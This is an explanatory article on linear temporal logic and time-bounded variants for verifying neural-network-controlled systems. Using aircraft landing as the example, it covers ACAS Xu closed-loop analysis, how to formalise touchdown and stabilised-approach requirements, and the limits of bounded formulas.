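# Linear temporal logic and its time-bounded variants for checking neural-network-controlled systems, with aircraft landing as the example

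## Neural-network controllers, trajectories and temporal formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. Its formulas combine conditions on a single moment, such as "the aircraft is below 10 metres", with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each formula is true or false of an entire history of the system. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed temporal reasoning of this kind as a single method for verifying both sequential and parallel programs.

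Researchers now also apply temporal logic to vehicles steered by a neural network. The network reads measurements and outputs a command, the vehicle moves, the measurements change, and the network runs again. A requirement such as "the aircraft lands before the runway ends" depends on repeated passes through this loop, so it can't be checked from a single network output. Aircraft landing is the example throughout.

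### The closed loop and its trajectories

Let x(t) be the state at time step t: a list of numbers that is enough to determine what can happen next. For a landing aircraft it might contain height, speed, pitch and distance to the runway. Let NN(x) be the command that the network outputs in state x, and let f be the physics of one time step. Then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), NN(x(t))).

The physical system and its controller together form a closed-loop system, and the sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2), … is a trajectory. The exact state at the start of an approach is unknown, so the model also includes a set of initial states, such as all heights from 30 to 40 metres.

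A toy version makes this concrete. Keep only the height h, in metres, and let h(t+1) = h(t) − NN(h(t)), with the two-neuron network

NN(h) = ReLU(h) − ReLU(h − 10).

ReLU(z), the larger of z and 0, is a standard building block of neural networks. For heights of zero and above, this network outputs the smaller of h and 10. The aircraft therefore descends 10 metres per step until less than that remains, and then descends the rest. From 35 metres the trajectory is 35, 25, 15, 5, 0, 0, 0, … The zeros continue forever, which matters because LTL formulas describe infinite trajectories. (A variant for trajectories that end has a section of its own.)

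Wind makes the next state uncertain, so one initial state can lead to many trajectories. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define the possible next states as x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ, where x is the current state, F gives the rate of change due to physics, u is the network, B describes how its commands affect the motion, ε is any disturbance from an allowed set and δ is the length of a time step. Some networks carry a memory from step to step. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, track this memory alongside the physical state, so the loop keeps the same form.

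A closed-loop system satisfies a formula if every trajectory satisfies it, from every initial state and under every allowed disturbance. A single violating trajectory refutes the formula, so a system can fail both a formula and its negation. In the toy loop, an approach from 30 metres is on the ground at step 3, while an approach from 40 metres is still at 10 metres, so the system fails both "the height is 0 at step 3" and "the height is not 0 at step 3".

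### Why a check of the network alone is not enough

Much work on neural-network verification is open-loop: it proves properties of a network's outputs for a set of inputs, one execution at a time. In the toy example, one could prove that the network outputs a descent of exactly 10 metres at every height above 10 metres. But if an updraft lifts the aircraft 10 metres per step, the trajectory from 35 metres becomes 35, 35, 35, … and the aircraft never lands. The updraft changes f but not the network, so every true statement about the network's inputs and outputs is still true.

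The best-known real case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. Its original design uses a very large lookup table, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks. A typical open-loop property requires the networks to advise a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks" because they do not guarantee safety over time. Whether a turn prevents a collision depends on how fast both aircraft fly and on what the networks advise in the seconds that follow.

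Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop instead. They started from the collision states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and repeatedly computed which states could have come one second earlier. They stopped when no predecessors remained or when they reached a valid starting state, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. To keep the search finite, they rounded the state to a grid before running the networks, then replayed any collisions on the original networks without rounding. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions favoured the system, but the search still found real collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one of them, the aircraft was moving away from the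 intruder's path until the advisories turned it back.

Simulation runs the whole loop, but only for the starting states that somebody picks. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft were losing vertical separation. The batches averaged 0.07 collisions each, or about seven in 150 million runs. The protected aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of these, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. A simulated collision proves that the system is unsafe, but even a large number of simulations without one proves nothing about the starting states between those simulated.

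### LTL formulas and what they mean

The smallest formulas are conditions on a single state. In the version of LTL that Hosseini and colleagues use for neural controllers, these are linear inequalities c·x ≤ d, where c is a list of fixed coefficients and d a fixed number. "Height at most 10" is h ≤ 10, and "height at least 10" is −h ≤ −10. With the distance s to the runway as a second state variable, "below a glide path of slope 0.05" is h − 0.05s ≤ 0. Larger formulas follow the grammar

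φ ::= c·x ≤ d | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | ○φ | φ U φ | □φ | ◇φ

where ¬, ∧ and ∨ are the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". Each formula has a truth value at each step t of a trajectory:

- c·x ≤ d is true at t if the state x(t) satisfies the inequality.
- ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ and φ ∨ ψ have their usual meaning at step t.
- ○φ ("next") is true at t if φ is true at t+1.
- ψ U φ ("until") is true at t if there is some i ≥ 0 such that φ is true at t+i and ψ is true at every step from t to t+i−1.
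- ◇φ ("eventually") is true at t if φ is true at t+i for some i ≥ 0.
- □φ ("always") is true at t if φ is true at t+i for every i ≥ 0.

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Here are the values on the toy trajectory from 35 metres:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height h | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| h ≤ 10 | false | false | false | true | true |
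| ○(h ≤ 10) | false | false | true | true | true |
| ◇(h ≤ 10) | true | true | true | true | true |
| □(h ≤ 10) | false | false | false | true | true |
| (h ≥ 20) U (h ≤ 5) | false | false | false | true | true |

The formula in the last row is false at step 0. There, "until" requires a step where h ≤ 5, with h ≥ 20 at every step before it. The first step where h ≤ 5 is step 3, but the height at step 2 is 15, which is below 20. With h ≥ 10 on the left, the formula would be true at step 0, since 35, 25 and 15 are all at least 10. At step 3 the formula is true with i = 0 because h ≤ 5 already holds, so the left-hand side doesn't matter.

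The operators ◇ and □ are shorthand, since ◇φ is the same as "true U φ" and □φ is the same as ¬◇¬φ. Hosseini and colleagues also include "release", which can be defined from U and negation. Operators can be nested, and their order matters. On a trajectory whose height h alternates 0, 5, 0, 5, … forever, □◇(h ≤ 0) is true because the aircraft always touches the ground again, while ◇□(h ≤ 0) is false because it never stays down.

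### Adding a deadline

The operators U, ◇ and □ range over an infinite future, while their bounded versions range only up to a given number k of steps ahead. ◇≤k p is true at t if p is true at t+i for some i from 0 to k, and □≤k p is true at t if p is true at t+i for every i from 0 to k. ψ U≤k φ adds to ψ U φ the requirement that φ become true at most k steps after t.

These operators add nothing to LTL that was not there before. "p is true at t+i" means the same as "○^i p is true at t", where ○^i stands for i copies of ○ in a row. A choice among the steps 0 to k is therefore a finite "or", and a condition on all of them is a finite "and":

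◇≤k p = p ∨ ○p ∨ … ∨ ○^k p

□≤k p = p ∧ ○p ∧ … ∧ ○^k p

The bounded "until" needs one case for each possible arrival time i. In case i, ψ is true at steps 0 to i−1 and φ is true at step i:

ψ U≤k φ = OR over i from 0 to k of (ψ ∧ ○ψ ∧ … ∧ ○^(i−1) ψ ∧ ○^i φ).

When i = 0, ψ does not have to hold at any step. With k = 2, the whole formula is φ ∨ (ψ ∧ ○φ) ∨ (ψ ∧ ○ψ ∧ ○○φ). On the toy trajectory from 35 metres, ◇≤3 (h ≤ 0) is false and ◇≤4 (h ≤ 0) is true. The toy loop satisfies ◇≤4 (h ≤ 0) from every initial height between 30 and 40 metres, since reaching the ground takes exactly four steps even from 40 metres.

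The paper by Hosseini and colleagues has two errors in these expansions. Where it introduces the bounded "until", it swaps ψ and φ, which gives the expansion of φ U≤k ψ. A later proof has the right order but starts the expansions of ◇≤k and □≤k at step 1. The second error changes verdicts. For example, the trajectory from 35 metres violates □≤4 (h ≤ 30) at step 0, but an expansion that starts at step 1 evaluates to true. The formulas above follow from the paper's definition of truth, which includes the present step.

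Written out as above, the bounded "until" contains k(k+1)/2 copies of ψ, or 5,050 for k = 100. The nested form φ ∨ (ψ ∧ ○(φ ∨ (ψ ∧ ○φ))) is equivalent to the version for k = 2, and at k = 100 nesting leaves only 100 copies of ψ. Bounds add up when operators are nested, so evaluating □≤4 ◇≤3 p requires looking as far as step 7, which is called the formula's horizon. With a time step of δ seconds, a horizon of k steps covers k·δ seconds. In signal temporal logic, which comes up later, deadlines are written directly in real time.

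Many verification tools check the reach-avoid property instead of arbitrary formulas. This property requires a system to reach a goal set G within T steps and avoid an unsafe set A throughout, which is the same, or nearly the same, as the LTL formula ◇≤T G ∧ □≤T ¬A. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines a forward version, which requires that for each initial state there is one step at which every trajectory from that state is in G. The LTL formula lets trajectories reach G at different steps. Suppose an aircraft passes through a gate at step 3 or step 4, depending on the gusts. Every trajectory satisfies ◇≤4 gate, but there is no single step at which all of them are in the gate. The paper's backward version is stricter still, because the same step must work for every initial state. Proving either version proves the LTL formula,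 and without disturbances the forward version is equivalent to it.

### Safety and liveness

Every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps. For example, once h exceeds 40, no continuation of the run can satisfy □(h ≤ 40). No finite run can violate a liveness property such as ◇(h ≤ 0), because the run could still satisfy it later. If the formula has a deadline, however, a run violates it when the deadline passes with h still above 0. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally defined liveness and showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

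"Until" is an example of such an intersection. The formula (h ≥ 20) U (h ≤ 5) combines the liveness property ◇(h ≤ 5) with the safety property that the height does not drop below 20 before it is at most 5. The toy trajectory satisfies the liveness property but violates the safety property at step 2. With the updraft, the aircraft that hovers at 35 metres forever satisfies the safety property but never gets down to 5 metres, though no finite stretch of heights is enough by itself to establish this.

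The words "by itself" matter in that sentence because the definition of liveness covers all conceivable sequences of states, whether or not a particular loop can produce them. Someone who also knows f and the network can see at step 1 that the state has repeated and that the aircraft will hover forever.

The formula ◇≤k p, by contrast, is a safety property. If p has not been true by step k, the requirement has failed permanently. A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, which is largely why bounded formulas are easier to check.

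### Sound and complete checks

Proving a safety property would ideally involve computing every state the loop can reach. This is usually too hard to do exactly, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If no state in this set violates the property, the loop satisfies it.

The toy loop shows how much precision this can lose. Suppose the starting height is anywhere between 30 and 40 metres, and the calculation tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. ReLU(h) lies between 30 and 40, and ReLU(h − 10) lies between 20 and 30, so the calculation puts their difference between 0 and 20. The true difference is always 10, but the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same h. It therefore puts the next height between 10 and 40 metres, when the real range is 20 to 30. One step later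 it gives −30 to 60, when the real range is 10 to 20. These bounds prove □≤2 (h ≤ 70) but not □≤2 (h ≤ 40), which is also true.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, give the usual terms for this. A sound analysis declares something correct only if it is correct, and a complete analysis declares it incorrect only if it is incorrect. Over-approximation gives soundness and sacrifices completeness. A careful tool returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose, rather than a false "incorrect", but the question is then still open. Simulation has the opposite profile: its failures are genuine, and its passes are not proofs. (Usage varies a little. Hosseini and colleagues also call a method complete when its "violated" answers are all genuine, even if it often returns "unknown".)

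Hosseini and colleagues work through a similar case with a small recurrent network whose two inputs lie between 0 and 1. Propagating bounds gives an output of at most 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. These bounds prove that the output is at most 2 at step 2, but they are too loose to settle whether this also holds at step 3. Hosseini and colleagues then encode the network exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are 0 or 1 and record whether each neuron is active. Solving the program shows that the output is 0 at every step.

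A compromise is to split the problem into smaller cases. If the toy loop's initial heights are split into 30–35 and 35–40, the same crude calculation gives 15–30 and 20–35 for the next step. Together these cover 15–35, which is tighter than the 10–40 obtained without splitting. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, presents a verifier that uses a far more refined version of this idea, splitting both the ranges of the state and the on/off cases of individual neurons.

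All of these guarantees apply to the model. Julian and Kochenderfer state that their proofs hold for the real system only if the aircraft stays within the assumed dynamics. Bak and Tran proved safety for a restricted case, with the protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but their proof covers the loop with rounded states, and they note that this does not prove the original loop safe.

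Time steps are part of the model too. Bak and Tran check for collisions once per second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 600 feet per second each, their relative position changes by 1,200 feet between checks, which is more than the 1,000-foot width of the collision zone. "Always no collision" can then be true at every step of a trajectory on which the aircraft collide. Bak and Tran suggest enlarging the initial set to compensate, while Clavière and colleagues bound the physical motion over the whole interval between control steps.

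## Writing a landing requirement as a formula

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, study a neural network that lands an aircraft using camera images of the runway. A later section covers how they verify it. They give two examples of landing requirements in LTL. With h for altitude and z for position along the runway, both in metres, and θ for pitch, these are

◇(θ = 0 ∧ h = 0)

□(z ≤ 3000)

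This report calls the two formulas the touchdown formula and the runway formula. According to the paper, the touchdown formula ensures that the aircraft has landed, and the runway formula ensures that it lands before the end of a 3,000-metre runway.

Both look reasonable, but neither works with the paper's own model of flight. The aircraft in that model flies at a constant 25 m/s, a time step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the network outputs u, the rate at which the pitch changes:

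z(t+1) = z(t) + 2.5 cos θ(t)

h(t+1) = h(t) + 2.5 sin θ(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 u(t)

So the aircraft moves 2.5 metres per step in whatever direction its nose points. The model includes neither brakes nor the ground, so the equations do not change when h reaches 0. Santa Cruz and Shoukry do not evaluate their two example formulas on these equations. The evaluations and repairs that follow use these equations and are not taken from the paper.

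### Exact equality

Suppose the aircraft starts at 50 metres and descends steadily at 3 degrees. Each step lowers it by 2.5 × sin 3°, or about 0.131 metres. Its altitude is about 0.02 metres at step 382 and −0.11 metres at step 383. Because the altitude crosses 0 between these steps, it is never exactly 0 at a step, and the touchdown formula is false.

The pitch condition fails as well, because the pitch is −3 degrees throughout. In this model the pitch is also the direction of flight, so θ = 0 means that the aircraft is not descending. To satisfy the formula, it has to level off at an altitude of exactly 0 from every initial state. The controller receives only a 16 × 16 image of black and white pixels. If two aircraft are one centimetre apart in altitude and produce the same images, they get the same commands and stay one centimetre apart, so they can't both be at 0 on the same step.

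A tolerance band can repair the formula, but it must be at least as wide as the drop in one step. A 3-degree descent from 50.1 metres, for example, skips the band 0 ≤ h ≤ 0.1, going from 0.12 metres at step 382 to −0.01 metres at step 383. The band −0.1 ≤ h ≤ 0.1 is wide enough for descents of up to about 4.6 degrees. The one-sided condition h ≤ 0.1 is safer still because no descent can skip it. But it also holds far below ground, so a formula that uses it should refer to the first step on which it becomes true.

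### The runway formula and the sign of z

If the aircraft starts over the beginning of the runway (the threshold, z = 0) and flies level, its position is exactly 3,000 metres at step 1200 and 3,002.5 metres at step 1201. It therefore violates □(z ≤ 3000) just after two minutes.

Landing does not prevent a violation of the runway formula, because the aircraft in the model keeps moving after it reaches the ground. If the 50-metre descent begins 600 metres before the threshold, the aircraft reaches the ground 354 metres past the threshold and violates the formula at step 1442, when its modelled position is 139 metres underground. As long as the pitch stays within 60 degrees of level, every step adds at least 1.25 metres to z, so every such trajectory eventually violates the formula. The exceptions are aircraft that fly almost vertically or turn back on themselves, for example by looping.

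All of this assumes that z grows during the approach, as the flight equations require. But in the same paper's camera model, z is the distance from the camera to the near end of the runway, so it must be positive while the runway is in front of the camera and shrink as the aircraft approaches. The caption to the paper's camera images fits the camera model, with positions of 1000, 400 and 5 metres and altitudes of 1000, 300 and 5 metres at what appear to be steps 1, 300 and 1000. However, the pitch in the caption is never negative, although the aircraft is descending and positive pitch produces a climb in the flight equations. The speed doesn't fit either, because the first two points are 922 metres apart in a straight line, but 299 steps of 2.5 metres cover only 748 metres.

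If z decreases as the aircraft flies forward, the runway formula is trivially true, because an aircraft that starts 1,000 metres before the threshold and keeps flying forward always has z ≤ 3000. Even an aircraft that crosses the whole runway at an altitude of 500 metres and flies on satisfies the formula. The far end of the runway is at z = −3000, so the correct limit would be z ≥ −3000, which level flight from the threshold would violate at step 1201.

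The runway formula is therefore either false or true for practically every approach, depending on the sign convention for z. In both cases, its truth doesn't depend on whether the aircraft lands, because the formula doesn't contain h. From here on, z is 0 at the threshold and increases in the direction of flight.

### Touchdown limits from certification rules

A better formula needs realistic numbers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rule *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) sets limits for automatic landing systems. The aircraft should touch down between 60 and 823 metres past the threshold, with its outboard landing gear within 21 metres of the centre line of a 45-metre-wide runway. It should also stay within its structural load limit. One accepted way to show this includes keeping the sink rate at touchdown to no more than 10 feet per second (3.05 m/s), or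 the aircraft's certified limit if that is higher.

EASA states these limits as probabilities. When wind, weight and the other variables follow their expected distributions, landing too early, too late and too far to the side should each have a probability of at most about one in a million. With one variable held at its worst value, the maximum probability is one in 100,000, and the limit for landing late moves to 914 metres. An LTL formula allows no exceptions, so a system can meet EASA's limits and still have rare trajectories that violate the formula. Proving the formula does not show that the system meets EASA's limits either, because the proof covers only the winds in the model.

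Authorities also judge landings one at a time, which is closer to LTL. *Operational demonstration form Auto Approach and Auto Land Performance* (2016), from Kosovo's civil aviation authority (AACK), counts an automatic landing as successful if, among other things, the aircraft touches down between 60 and 900 metres past the threshold and no relevant system fails.

All these figures come from rules written for landing systems that are not camera-based. The automatic landing rules in EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* (2022) apply to aircraft that use an instrument, microwave or satellite-based landing system, all of which rely on equipment at the airport.

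### Touching down in the right place

Write *air* for h > 0.1, *ground* for h ≤ 0.1, and *zone* for 60 ≤ z ≤ 823. The first repair is

(air ∧ z ≤ 3000) U (ground ∧ zone).

The 50-metre descent that starts at z = −600 satisfies this formula. The aircraft's altitude is 0.15 metres at step 381 and 0.02 metres at step 382, when z is 354. Other safety limits, such as a corridor around the glide path, can go to the left of the U.

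The weaker formula ◇(ground ∧ zone) places no condition on what happens before touchdown in the zone, so it is true of an aircraft that hits the grass 146 metres short of the threshold, bounces, and comes down again 300 metres past it. The "until" formula is false of this trajectory because neither side of the U is true when the aircraft hits the grass.

### Staying on the ground

The "until" formula places no condition on anything after touchdown. It is also true of an aircraft that touches down at 354 metres, bounces and climbs away. Requiring the aircraft to stay down excludes this:

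(air ∧ z ≤ 3000) U (ground ∧ zone ∧ □ground).

Under the paper's equations, the 50-metre descent satisfies □ground because the aircraft sinks through the runway and keeps descending forever. Changing the formula can't fix this, because the model doesn't include the ground.

The simplest fix is to make the landed state absorbing, meaning that every variable keeps its value from the first step on the ground onward. The 50-metre descent then reaches z = 354 and stays there for the rest of its infinite trajectory. The runway formula also now makes sense, because it is true if the aircraft touches down before the runway ends.

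This fix has two drawbacks. First, it makes bouncing impossible in the model, so □(ground → □ground) holds whatever the network does. A proof of that formula would therefore provide no evidence that the real aircraft stays down. Checking for bounces requires a model that allows them. Second, the fix leaves out the time the aircraft needs to stop. In the model, an aircraft that touches down at 2,900 metres at 25 m/s stays there forever and satisfies □(z ≤ 3000).

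A better model lets the aircraft roll after touchdown and adds its speed v to the state, starting at 25 m/s. On the ground, z grows by 0.1v per step, and v falls by 0.2 m/s per step (braking at 2 m/s²) until it reaches 0. Only the stopped state is absorbing. The aircraft therefore takes 125 steps and 157.5 metres to stop. The aircraft that touches down at 2,900 metres now ends up 57.5 metres beyond the runway and violates □(z ≤ 3000), as it should. The aircraft that touches down at 354 metres stops at 511 metres, at step 507.

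### Touching down gently

An aircraft that dives at 10 degrees from 50 metres, starting 100 metres before the threshold, satisfies both "until" formulas in this model. It reaches the ground at step 115, 183 metres past the threshold. But its sink rate is 25 × sin 10°, or 4.3 m/s, well above the 3.05 m/s from EASA's rule.

At a constant 25 m/s, a sink rate of at most 3.05 m/s means a pitch of at least about −7 degrees. Write *soft* for θ ≥ −7°. It is tempting to add *soft* next to *ground*, but this puts it one step too late. The drop between steps t and t+1 depends on θ(t), the pitch before contact. If an aircraft dives at 10 degrees and jerks its nose level in the last tenth of a second, its pitch at the first ground step is 0, however hard it hits. (The paper's equations set no limit on how fast the pitch can change.) The condition belongs on the last step in the air:

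(air ∧ z ≤ 3000) U (air ∧ soft ∧ ○(ground ∧ zone ∧ □ground)).

The 3-degree descent satisfies this, with a sink rate of 1.3 m/s. The 10-degree dive does not, with or without the jerk at the end. A more realistic model would need separate limits for sink rate and pitch, because an aircraft can descend with its nose up.

Another way to require a gentle landing is □((air ∧ ○ground) → soft), which requires every touchdown to be soft. This formula is also true of an aircraft that never touches down. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* (Barnat, Bauch and colleagues, 2015) describes how to detect such cases. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula could be replaced by anything without changing the result. For an aircraft that never lands, *soft* could be replaced by "the pitch is 90 degrees" and the formula would still be true. The paper proposes adding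 a second requirement, that at least one trajectory makes the left side of the implication true. This is too weak for a landing because every trajectory should reach the ground, which the "until" formula already requires.

Barnat and colleagues also analysed a set of aeroplane landing requirements that a requirements engineer had written in LTL. After removing contradictions, they ran a tool that suggests missing requirements. Its first suggestion was "the plane will never land". They point out that this exposed a gap, because the required behaviour had never included a landing.

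The formulas show how this happened. Two of the four remaining requirements apply only if the plane is landing, and another only restricts when the undercarriage may be out. The fourth, ◇(landing U (undercarriage U slow)), was supposed to make the plane start landing, then lower its undercarriage, then slow to 100 mph. But an "until" is true at any moment when its right-hand side is true, so a single moment at 100 mph satisfies the whole formula, even if the plane never starts landing or lowers its undercarriage.

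### Coming to a stop

None of the "until" formulas requires the aircraft to brake. If its brakes fail after a soft touchdown at 354 metres, it rolls off the end of the runway 106 seconds later without violating any of them. Two more conditions deal with this:

□(ground → z ≤ 3000) ∧ ◇□(v ≤ 0).

The aircraft that stops at 511 metres satisfies both. The weaker formula, ◇(v ≤ 0), requires the aircraft to be stationary only at one moment, so an aircraft that stops, releases its brakes and rolls into the path of another also satisfies it.

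Whether ◇□ is right depends on what a trajectory represents. Barnat and colleagues' document lists ending up on the ground and never taking off again as forbidden behaviour. That makes sense if the trajectory covers an aircraft's whole working life, but if it covers a single landing, staying on the ground is the goal.

### Adding a deadline to the landing

"Until" sets no time limit, but this hardly matters in the model used so far, because z grows at every step and the touchdown zone ends at 823 metres. If the pitch stays within 10 degrees of level, an aircraft that starts at z = −600 has left the zone by step 578.

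This changes once the model allows a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing, climbs away and tries again. The condition z ≤ 3000 then has to come off the left of the U, since a go-around normally continues past the end of the runway. Without it, the formula is true of an aircraft that circles for five hours and lands on its twentieth attempt. A deadline of 600 steps, or one minute, rules this out:

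air U≤600 (air ∧ soft ∧ ○(ground ∧ zone ∧ □ground)).

The 3-degree descent satisfies this with more than 200 steps to spare. The deadline applies only to the touchdown, and □ground still requires the aircraft to stay on the ground forever after that.

### A published formula for the final approach

Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, use an "until" formula of much the same shape. They built a camera-based landing system for a simulated light aircraft, in which a neural network finds the runway in the image and conventional controllers steer. Their requirement is that five limits hold until the aircraft is down to 15 feet. They based the limits on sources from the US Federal Aviation Administration and on pilot experience:

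| Quantity | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Forward speed | from 5 knots below to 10 knots above 1.3 times the stall speed |
| Sideways speed | at most 3 knots |
| Vertical speed | no climbing, and at most twice the sink rate of a 3-degree descent |
| Sideways position | between two lines at 2 degrees to the centre line, meeting 3,048 metres past the threshold |
| Height | above a 2.3-degree line that meets the ground at the threshold, and below a 3.7-degree line that meets it 610 metres further on |

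Shoouri and colleagues compared these limits with data from two real flights, a regional jet flying to New York and a Cessna 172 over Ann Arbor. Both aircraft broke the forward speed limit, and the jet also broke the height limit at the very end. The researchers suggest that sensor noise may have caused the violations, and note that the limits are rough estimates that pilots do not have to follow exactly. Approximate limits are a difficulty for LTL requirements because a formula is either satisfied or violated, so a pilot who is briefly one knot too fast violates it just as much as one who crashes.

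The sideways limit, by contrast, is too loose. At the threshold it allows a deviation of 3,048 × tan 2°, or 106 metres, but the edge of a 45-metre runway is only 22.5 metres from the centre line. An aircraft could satisfy the whole formula and land beside the runway. In simulations that started off the glide path, Shoouri and colleagues found that large sideways offsets tended to break the limit on sideways speed, and large vertical offsets the limit on vertical speed. They describe the other three limits as loose enough to hold in most situations.

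The formula has no explicit deadline, but its height and speed limits together require the aircraft to get down to 15 feet within a fixed time. The upper line of the height limit falls to 15 feet at 539 metres past the threshold, so an aircraft still above 15 feet there violates the formula. The speed limit prevents it from delaying its arrival at that point by slowing down.

Below 15 feet the formula imposes nothing, so an aircraft could pass the test and then dive into the runway. Nesting the formulas closes the gap. With *limits* for the five conditions and 15 feet rounded to 4.6 metres:

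limits U (h ≤ 4.6 ∧ (air U (air ∧ soft ∧ ○(ground ∧ zone ∧ □ground)))).

The inner "until" starts at the step where the outer one ends.

### From a written rule to a formula

Most aviation rules exist only as prose. One of the better-known rules is in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Stabilized Approach*, a briefing note for operators and pilots. An approach is stabilised if the aircraft is on the correct flight path, its speed is between V_REF (the reference landing speed) and V_REF + 20 knots, its sink rate is at most 1,000 feet per minute, and several other criteria are met. If the approach is not stabilised below 500 feet in good visibility, or below 1,000 feet in instrument conditions, the crew must go around immediately. The foundation's task force found that unstabilised approaches were a causal factor in 66 per cent of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents between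 1984 and 1997.

Write *stable* for the criteria, *low* for being airborne below 500 feet, and *goaround* for the aircraft being in a go-around. The rule for good visibility becomes

□((low ∧ ¬stable) → goaround).

An aircraft that drops below V_REF at 300 feet and goes around at that same step satisfies this formula. If ◇*goaround* replaces *goaround*, the go-around no longer has to be immediate, so the formula is also true of an aircraft that stays unstabilised all the way down, hits the runway hard and only then climbs away. Checking the criteria only at 500 feet is also too weak, since an aircraft can be stable there but sinking at 1,500 feet per minute at 200 feet.

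NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) automates this kind of translation. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, explains that users write requirements in a restricted English called FRETish. The tool translates each sentence into both future-time and past-time temporal logic. Users can simulate the result to check that it matches what they meant. A sentence can specify the period in which it applies, a condition, and a timing such as "always", "immediately" or "after n time steps". One NASA example is "FSM shall always satisfy (limits & autopilot) => pullup". In the same pattern, the foundation's rule would be "Aircraft shall always satisfy (low & !stable) => goaround", which corresponds to the formula above.

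A tool can't supply details that the rule leaves open. The briefing note elsewhere exempts deviations that are only transient, without defining "transient". If it means less than two seconds, or 20 steps, the formula becomes

□(□≤20 (low ∧ ¬stable) → ○^20 goaround).

An aircraft that is below V_REF for half a second may now continue its landing. The criterion that "only small changes in heading/pitch" are needed also requires a number. The criterion that the crew has completed all briefings and checklists requires a variable that a model of flight would not normally contain. The state in Santa Cruz and Shoukry's model consists only of position, altitude and pitch, so even *goaround* has no counterpart in it.

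The go-around rule also conflicts with the one-minute deadline for landing. An aircraft that meets a long gust at 300 feet has to go around, and then it can't touch down in time. Adding "∨ goaround" to the right-hand side of the U≤600 formula removes the conflict, but then an aircraft that goes around on every approach satisfies both requirements without ever landing. Allowing go-arounds only when the approach is unstabilised is not enough, because the aircraft could fly every approach badly. To rule this out, the specification needs either a limit on the number of attempts or a separate requirement ◇□ground, with no deadline.

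## The case for full LTL over infinite trajectories

Somebody has to choose the time bound in a bounded formula. In the go-around formula, the 600 steps came from the requirement. Often the bound comes from the verification tool instead. When the tool's over-approximation becomes too loose after some number of steps, the user sets the bound to the last step at which the tool still gives an answer.

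People who favour full LTL object that such a deadline is not part of the requirement. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that a guarantee lasting seconds is often not enough for a system in real use. Their example is adaptive cruise control, which has to be safe however long the trip is. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) want a neural network that chooses antibiotic doses to be safe over any number of doses. Similarly, an aircraft in a holding pattern has to stay clear of terrain for as long as it holds. A proof for all time covers missions of any length, while a proof over 600 steps has to be redone for a longer mission.

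### What bounded formulas cannot express

Over an aircraft's whole working life, □◇ground is true if the aircraft always lands again, and ◇□ground is true if it eventually lands for good. Natural bounded versions are □≤100 ◇≤10 ground and ◇≤100 □≤10 ground. Here are four trajectories on which to compare them:

- *Alternating*: on the ground at every even step and in the air at every odd step.
- *Growing gaps*: on the ground only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.
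- *Late*: in the air until step 999, then on the ground forever.
- *Departing*: on the ground until step 500, then in the air forever.

| Trajectory | □◇ground | □≤100 ◇≤10 ground | ◇□ground | ◇≤100 □≤10 ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternating | true | true | false | false |
| Growing gaps | true | false | false | false |
| Late | true | false | true | false |
| Departing | false | true | false | true |

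Both bounded formulas are incorrectly true of the departing aircraft, which never comes back, and incorrectly false of the late one, which lands and stays on the ground.

No time-bounded formula is equivalent to □◇ground or ◇□ground, however large its bounds. Let k be the bounded formula's horizon, and compare an aircraft that stays on the ground forever with one that stays on the ground through step k and then flies forever. The first satisfies both unbounded formulas, and the second violates both. But the two trajectories are identical through step k, so the bounded formula has the same truth value on both.

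Bounding only one of the two operators doesn't work either. For every n, the formula □◇≤n ground is false of the trajectory with growing gaps, because some gap is longer than n. The formula ◇≤n □ground is false of an aircraft that lands for good at step n+1.

A bounded and an unbounded formula can still have the same truth value for a particular closed loop. The toy loop satisfies both ◇(h ≤ 0) and ◇≤4 (h ≤ 0). But someone has to find the bound of 4, and a check up to step 3 would not have indicated whether any such bound exists.

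### Proving "always" with an inductive invariant

Nobody can compute an infinite trajectory to its end, so the standard way to prove a □ property is to find an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains all initial states and that no step leaves. If the set also contains no unsafe state, the system is safe forever.

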